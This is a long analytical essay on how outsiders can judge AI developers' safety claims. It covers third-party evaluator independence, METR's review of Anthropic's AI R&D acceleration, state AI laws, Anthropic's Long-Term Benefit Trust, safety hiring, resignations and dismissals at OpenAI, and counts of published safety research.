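Who pays an auditor can matter as much as what the auditor can access. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI developers still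 choose their own evaluators, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment.

METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations and taking no payment from developers, though they give it free model access and usage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access, and may worry that a harsh report will stop it from being invited back. A consultancy such as Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is also working with Anthropic, may have other contracts to consider too.

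Control over publication has caused the most open disagreement. Two people told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that as recently as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter demanding fully independent reviews and protection for the reviewers.

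By 15 October Anthropic had agreed to terms with METR that were closer to what Amodei had promised. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Newer evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

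A developer that can block publication will tend to block the worst reviews, so a favourable review that does appear is weaker evidence than it looks. An observer should therefore ask what terms a review was done under before giving it much weight.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most revealing outside review so far began before those terms existed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

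METR's review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, staff numbers and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic excluded some especially sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld a few items METR wanted. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it checked Anthropic's measurements rather than making its own.

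METR's main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about how to do the analysis. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was.

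METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

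A twelvefold gain for individuals can be compatible with a doubling for the company. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying labour by some factor multiplies the rate of discovery only by the square root of that factor, so labour would have to rise four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. The match with the staff's answers is encouraging, but it depends on several rough assumptions.

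Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some disagreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was less sure how far the acceleration extended to messier work that is hard to grade.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could report only that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them. The published analysis is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling, and METR says the hidden evidence supports about a doubling. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

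There are some reasons to accept that judgement. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, so METR changed its mind in response to the evidence. METR also criticised Anthropic, which had given it access. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report that its models were improving twice as fast was hardly bad news for investors. Anthropic's willingness to have the headline figure published is therefore weaker evidence of openness than if the figure could only have hurt the company.

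### What Anthropic had told the public in August

METR criticized the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor mattered because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace of progress.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one key indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

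METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

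This is a good example of what outside checks can add. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, so nobody could call it false just from reading it. It left out doubt that the company had expressed privately, and only someone with both versions could have found the omission. A scorecard based on public documents would probably have given Anthropic credit for publishing the report. But the check took almost 12 weeks after publication to reach the public, which is a long time if the question is whether progress is speeding up.

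Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own. He wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, making the risks worse. He did not answer METR's criticism of the August report in his statement.

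The defence is plausible, since a recipe for faster AI research would be dangerous to publish, but it does not explain why only METR should see the evidence. A second evaluator or a government body could read the full report of about 100 pages without giving competitors anything. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain it, by subpoena if necessary.

In the week of METR's publication, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have hastened this, but Anthropic was also doing its own analysis, and securities law gives companies strong reasons not to mislead investors.

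### What laws and agreements now require

So far most developers have given evaluators access voluntarily. Several American states have begun to require parts of this, and the White House has negotiated a voluntary agreement with the largest companies. The dates for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), those for Illinois's audits from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the deadlines under the White House Accord from Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

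| Rule | When it applies | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year, if they are large frontier developers |
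| White House Accord (voluntary) | By 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors |

The six companies with deadlines under the Accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. RBC-Ukraine notes that the Accord does not specify how reviewers should do their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor with little access and no right to publish. Of the audit requirements in the table, only Illinois's is legally binding, and it does not begin for another year.

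A legal duty makes good behaviour more common but less informative about the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 100 developers are committed to openness and 60 are not. With no law, 36 of the committed developers and 18 of the others publish a safety framework, so a developer that publishes is 67% likely to be committed (36 of 54). If a law requires publication, and 39 of the committed developers and 57 of the others comply, a developer that publishes is only about 41% likely to be committed (39 of 96), compared with 40% of all developers.

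A regulator who wants to read the frameworks is much better off with 96 instead of 54, but a job applicant who was using them to judge the company's motives has lost a piece of evidence. She would learn more from what the company does that the law doesn't require, such as giving evaluators publication rights.

The more strongly a law compels a developer to comply, the less its compliance reveals about its attitude. A first violation of the RAISE Act can cost a developer up to $1 million, which Anthropic was earning about every eight minutes at the pace it reported in July 2026. A company indifferent to its reputation could treat that as a small business expense, so a developer's prompt compliance might still be some evidence of its attitude. Whistleblower protections, by contrast, make it more likely that somebody will expose a false report, which makes every other document the company publishes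 more credible.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also designed a check that sits partly outside the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic and are charged with protecting the company's public mission. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees hold a special class of share that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors, but Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees depend on the company for most of what they know about it.

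Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors, who can replace the chief executive, so on paper it has more power than any external evaluator. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman questioned whether this power was real. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large it had to be. If a few investors and founders could assemble the votes, the trustees would have power only as long as they did not use it against those shareholders.

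Stein-Perlman later obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware, which gave the missing voting thresholds. Doubts remained, because how hard a threshold is to reach depends on who holds the shares. The Trust has since used its basic power to choose directors, appointing Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. Neither appointment tested what would happen if the trustees wanted something that large shareholders opposed.

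The 2026 versions of the RSP also gave the Trust a say over some risk reports and their outside reviewers. Its say over reviewers addresses the weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed, because someone other than the company's managers can influence who checks the company. But this power comes from a policy that Anthropic can amend, so it is less secure than the right to elect directors.

A share sale will also change who could outvote the trustees. Anyone relying on the Trust should check the company's securities filings for the distribution of votes and the exact conditions for changing the Trust's powers. If the trustees publicly refused to approve a risk report, that would be better evidence than either.

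### What checks cannot settle

Some claims about safeguards are hard for anyone to verify, including the developer. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its safety classifiers had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. It then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An auditor reading Anthropic's documents during those months would have found a sincere but mistaken description of the safeguards. Attacking the system might have exposed the gap, but a failed attack does not show that other attacks would also fail.

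Security claims are even harder to check, because a competent thief leaves few traces. Giving evaluators more access can also create new targets. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and others later tried to reach its internal data through a part of its system that it had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. Developers therefore have good reason to worry about leaks, even if they may also use that worry as an excuse for secrecy.

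An audit is also only as demanding as the standard it applies. xAI wrote that it "may utilize" certain safety procedures, and no auditor could find it in breach of that sentence. Anthropic could pass an audit of its current RSP while doing things the 2023 version forbade. A clean audit of a weak policy may even do harm if customers take it as proof of safety. Reviewers can avoid this by assessing the risk itself, as METR did, instead of checking only whether the company followed its own rules.

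Some trust in the developer remains necessary even with a capable and independent evaluator, because the evaluator chooses what to ask for without knowing everything the developer has. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic after reading its August report, provided "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR's access covered 11 weeks, and a company makes important decisions year-round. A developer that wanted to mislead an evaluator could also keep a damaging result out of the records it expected to hand over.

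Checks make such deception riskier because more people have to take part in it or overlook it. For example, the employees who wrote a missing document will know it is missing, even if the evaluator never does.

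## What hiring, resignations and dismissals show

Employees see more of an AI developer than any evaluator can ask to see, but few of them speak publicly. Outsiders therefore have to draw inferences from whom the company hires, who leaves and what those who leave say.

### Hiring for safety

A large safety team may lack relevant experience, report to the executive whose launch it would delay, or have no power to delay a launch. The same company may also employ lobbyists who oppose the rules its safety team wants. The size of the team is easier to estimate than any of these facts, but probably less informative.

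The best recent estimate of the share of AI company employees who work on safety comes from *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg that appeared in Mint. The companies declined to give Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. It counted 119 of them at Anthropic, about 6% of the roughly 2,000 employees the company had that February, according to Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). The share at the other three companies combined was under 3%.

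These numbers could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report flaws for a reward, but it must have missed staff who say little about their work online. Anthropic objected that safety is part of all its key teams' work, and that the estimate "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low. None of the three offered a better figure, though any of them could settle the question by publishing one and defining who it counts.

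Even an accurate count would measure influence poorly. Olson complained that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and that only about a dozen people did the core work on the protein research that won Hassabis a Nobel Prize. She meant that companies get a lot of credit for small efforts, but the protein example suggests that a small team can achieve a great deal if the company backs it.

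Job postings give an idea of where a company is growing. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined companies' vacancies in early March. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of vacancies at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research roles made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson did not give a separate share for safety, and caution that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Any company with fast-growing revenue would hire salespeople, so the increase is weak evidence of either company's attitude to safety.

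Experience is harder to count, but a former OpenAI safety leader described a gap in it. David Robinson spent three and a half years at the company, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of its current frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Robinson wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague there who had experience making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

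Joshua Achiam, who had led safety-related teams at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". He argued that the practices of a year earlier had suited the models of 2025 but could no longer prevent serious incidents. He had announced in July that he was leaving after almost nine years, as Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) reported, so he was not defending an employer.

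Robinson was describing only the people he had met, but he wrote the company's safety reports and would probably have come across an aviation safety expert if one had been involved in them. His point is about ability, which the invented laboratory Larch lacked. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and Google don't hire such experts either, and doubts that hiring them would be enough to make superintelligent systems safe. Robinson regards alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as intended, as a scientific problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

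In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety staff under Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wanted safety staff to have an earlier say in decisions about models and launches. The new structure could give them that, but the executive who hears their objections is also responsible for the research those objections would delay.

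A developer's decisions when safety conflicts with its release plans are more informative than its organisation chart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that every model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to release. It says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, so it is unclear whether the group sees all of them. It also says that OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. That is better evidence of a power to delay than any job title, although the account is OpenAI's own and the company had recently had a serious accident. According to Olson, former employees of AI companies had earlier complained that they rarely saw safety concerns hold back a model.

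Less is known about lobbying. Denain and Hutcheson found ten vacancies for selling to government at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but selling software to an agency is not lobbying. American companies must name their federal lobbyists in public filings, which also list the bills they worked on but not what they asked for. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, by Wiblin, describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that he said Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only by proving to one particular federal court that there was an imminent risk, and each order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also bar states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, is a critic of the draft, but its terms are better evidence of what Anthropic wanted from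 Congress than its lobbyists' résumés could be.

### The changing leadership of OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks and find ways to reduce them. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* covers the early history below. Tang's *OpenAI names Dylan Scandinaro, who worked on AGI safety at Anthropic* gives the salary, and The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* covers the appointment that followed. The Financial Times reported the last change, and ETV Bharat's Hindi service summarised that report.

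| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over |
| Spring 2025 | Candela left to become an intern on a healthcare team, and the Safety Advisory Group, under Sandhini Agarwal, took charge of governance |
| December 2025 | OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at up to $555,000 a year |
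| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic as head |
| July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team, and Scandinaro moved to work on the safety of AI that improves itself |

None of the three heads kept the job for a year. OpenAI disputes the last entry. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were taking over the work. Constantin points out that OpenAI and the Financial Times largely agree on the arrangement and disagree about whether to call it a disbandment. In April 2025 OpenAI had likewise told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work.

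A regulator can ask who would now tell the company that a model is too dangerous to release, and how long that person has been in the job, because a newcomer may not know what predecessors promised. One former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so closely held that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

The turnover among safety staff is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because OpenAI was also losing senior people in other areas. Expansión reported that Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, left in August 2026 after eight years, and that the chief revenue officer left after eight months. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems who left in July, had been there since 2021. Someone who looked only at the safety departures could mistake a disorganised company for one that was pushing out its safety staff. In either case, the safety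 work has to continue through repeated changes of leadership.

### Four resignations compared

People who resign and then criticise their employer often know things that outsiders don't. How much their criticism is worth depends on how specific it is, what they were in a position to see, and what they gave up.

| Who left | What they were in a position to know | What they said | What leaving cost |
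|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | He had worked there since 2022 | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | He risked his vested shares by refusing to sign an exit agreement |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | He co-led the Superalignment team | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | The leadership of his team; the financial cost is not public |
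| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Sharma led the Safeguards Research team | It was hard to let "our values govern our actions" | Not public |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Coxon had spent three years on research into training models, first at OpenAI | "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Not public, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares |

Leike was describing decisions that affected his own team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he said the problem had developed over years. His team reportedly didn't get all the computing power it was promised, which supports the part of his account he was best placed to know about but doesn't prove his broader charge.

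Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, had left by that August. Longterm Wiki gives the numbers as 14 out of about 30. Others could in principle check his claim, which is still the most specific retention figure for a safety team at any of these companies. But it is one former employee's estimate and depends on whom he counted.

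Sharma's letter is much harder to use. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" but did not specify a reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Nothing in the quoted passages links the letter to Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, which happened the same month. An employee might write such a letter after seeing managers overrule a safety team, or because years of ordinary compromises had weighed on their conscience.

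Coxon had seen both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

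Two people still at Anthropic then publicly backed part of this. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that AI companies continue developing AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Current employees have more to lose by saying such things than people who have already left. But Hubinger and Marks mostly confirmed what Anthropic's staff believe about the danger, and people who share that belief can still disagree about whether working at Anthropic reduces the danger or increases it.

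### Why silence was weak evidence

From at least 2019, OpenAI required departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many, those shares were most of their pay. The agreements also required them to keep the terms secret, so outsiders who judged OpenAI by its former employees' silence could not tell that the company was in effect paying for it. The practice became public in May 2024 because Kokotajlo refused to sign and described the terms to a journalist.

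Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 100 people leaving a company have serious concerns about its safety, and that the other 50 would never criticise it. If the leavers can speak freely and 40% of the worried ones do, 20 people speak out. Of the 80 who stay silent, 30 are worried, or about 38%. If the threat of losing their shares reduces the proportion of worried leavers who speak from 40% to 4%, only two speak out, and 48 of the 98 silent leavers are worried, or 49%. A leaver's silence is therefore mildly reassuring when leavers can speak freely, but gives an outsider almost no information when they could lose their shares for speaking.

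The same reasoning applies to vague criticism. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter arguing that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for giving few details. Vagueness could be a sign of a weak case, but people with a strong case might also be vague if giving details could get them sued.

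OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms after public criticism. But Gwern wrote that, as of July 2025, the company could still bar former employees from selling their vested shares and had not promised to refrain from doing so. If so, people who had left still had a financial reason to stay on good terms with the company. A job applicant can ask to see the exit agreement and the rules for selling shares before accepting an offer.

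### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during it. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety bodies, and OpenAI replied the next day.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. By his account, the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. He had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and he believes those warnings were the real reason for his dismissal.

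Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Associated Press (2026) reported that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

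Wang's account is the most concrete. She said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and that nobody had done so. While she still had the access, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once, according to Financial Express. The three also denied leaking information about the design of OpenAI's latest models to The Information, a technology news outlet.

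OpenAI's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered, but gave no details because they generally keep employment matters private. They wrote that the decisions were unrelated to raising concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also promised to keep working with outside evaluators.

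Outsiders cannot tell which policy each researcher is supposed to have broken or what information was involved. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company could find a real breach and punish it more harshly because the person had become a nuisance. To test for that, someone would have to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things but had not criticised the company.

OpenAI called its policies clear, but the researchers wrote that people were developing policies as they went along during an unprecedented investigation. Dated copies of the policies and of any approvals Korbak and Balesni received should show which account is more accurate. METR could also describe what Korbak told it, if its agreements allow that. A lawsuit might make the documents public, but a private settlement could keep them secret permanently.

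Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to work less with METR. But METR was one of the four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, so the company has not stopped working with it. Mowshowitz thinks the terms still fall short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

The dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking openly, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure how much they may safely tell an evaluator, so they may say less than the rules permit. Evaluators who interview OpenAI staff should allow for this. A lack of complaints in the coming months will be less reassuring than it would have been before October.

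### Counting resignations fairly

People often compare companies by the number of employees who gave a warning when they left. This can mislead badly if the companies differ in size or in how freely people can speak. Suppose two invented developers, Heron and Plover, have 1,000 and 5,000 employees. In one year, 100 people leave Heron and 500 leave Plover, and four of the leavers from each company publicly criticise its approach to safety.

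Heron and Plover look equally bad by number of critics, with four each. As a share of leavers, Heron looks five times worse, because its four critics are 4% of 100 leavers, while Plover's are 0.8% of 500. But suppose that half of Heron's worried leavers speak out and only one in 20 of Plover's do, because Plover is known for suing its critics. Then Plover looks twice as bad, because it had 80 worried leavers, or 16% of the total, while Heron had eight, or 8%.

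The ranking depends on the share of worried leavers who speak out, which nobody can observe. If that share were one in five at Plover instead of one in 20, Plover would have had only 20 worried leavers, or 4%, and Heron would look worse again. A count of public resignations is therefore most useful for tracking one company over a period when its size and its rules on speaking publicly have not changed much.

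Nolan notes that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes from people who resigned until Coxon left. Its staff may have had less to complain about, but Anthropic was also smaller, with about half as many employees as OpenAI in early 2026, according to Olson's *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, also writes that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing the risk of extinction in public, and that lack of permission is a particular problem at Anthropic.

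The views people held before they joined matter too. A company that recruits people who fear AI will have more departing employees who are worried about it than a company that doesn't, even if the two behave identically. Some people resign because of the technology rather than the company. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He said he had enjoyed the work and loved the people. Giving up that job is good evidence of his own beliefs, but little evidence about whether Google keeps its word.

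Robinson's criticism carries somewhat more weight because Achiam remembered him as a sober colleague who had not arrived with settled opinions about existential risk. That made him less likely than many safety researchers to leave with a warning no matter what he found there.

Employees who own a lot of shares have a financial reason to think well of the company, and those who resign before a share sale may give up a lot of money. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of shares, and someone who has already sold theirs can afford to leave. A resignation after a buyback may therefore be weaker evidence of conviction than one before it. Continued silence after a buyback is slightly more reassuring, because money is less likely to be the reason for it.

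### Whether safety staff change decisions or lend credibility

Some critics think that people who take safety jobs mainly help the company's reputation. They argue that these employees reassure customers and regulators, while managers make the same decisions they would have made anyway. Each safety-minded person who joins also makes it easier to recruit the next, much as the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) helped Anthropic recruit such people.

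Robinson's career fits this worry fairly well. For three and a half years, outsiders could take some comfort from the detailed safety reports he produced. He then concluded that the culture behind them was broken and that the company was moving too fast for him to change it from within, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. But the reports also gave outsiders information they could use against the company. Mowshowitz thought the GPT-6 Astra report showed serious problems to anyone who read it carefully.

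Wiblin is more hopeful about what staff can do. He argues that companies fear their employees will decide they are working for the bad guys, because the companies would then struggle to keep and hire the people they need. On this view, employees' objections carry weight because the employees could leave. The argument applies less to a safety team whose departure would not slow the next model than to people whom competitors would also like to hire.

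Job titles don't reliably show which kind of team a company has. One former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power, and OpenAI moved him to other work. A job applicant could ask the people she would work with when they last wanted to delay a release, whether they succeeded and for how long. If nobody can think of an example, either the team has never needed to object or it has learned not to, and she should ask someone who has left which it is.

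## What published safety research shows

The papers that a developer's safety staff publish are also part of its record. Outsiders can check a paper's methods and sometimes rerun its experiments, which they can't do with a promise or a job title. They hope to learn from the papers whether the developer understands the risks of its models, spends seriously on reducing them, and reports unwelcome results honestly.

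Published papers are most useful as evidence of a developer's understanding, because a competent experiment is hard to fake. Larch, the invented laboratory that didn't know how to draw out its models' abilities, would struggle to publish a convincing paper on the subject. Papers are much weaker evidence of spending, because a paper may have taken two people a month or a large team a year, and companies rarely disclose which. Honesty is even harder to judge, because readers see only the results that a company chose to release.

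### Counting papers

Most comparisons of companies' safety research start by counting papers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), researchers at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had released between January 2022 and July 2024. Each paper had to appear on the company's website or have a first author who worked there, and it had to be relevant to building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The total includes papers that an error in their code had initially left out.

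Of these, 31 were about better ways of using human feedback to train models, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal numbers to try to work out how it reasons. Another ten dealt with robustness and nine with safety evaluations. Only one involved "model organisms", simple models that researchers build to misbehave so that they can study the problem. None was about control, meaning ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on risks from AI systems interacting with each other, partly because they excluded relevant DeepMind work for reasons such as a first author from elsewhere or a title without their keywords.

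The Future of Life Institute uses a newer list of safety research for one indicator in its Summer 2026 index. Stein-Perlman compiled most of the list for AI Lab Watch, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. It includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale risks from misuse or misalignment, but excludes system cards and papers on hallucinations (false statements a model makes up). Anthropic has 46 entries, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta nine and Alibaba four. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai have none.

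The leaders rank in a different order by number of conference papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. The model classified 2,328 as safety papers. Of these, 107 had at least one author from Google DeepMind, 74 had one from OpenAI and 51 had one from Anthropic.

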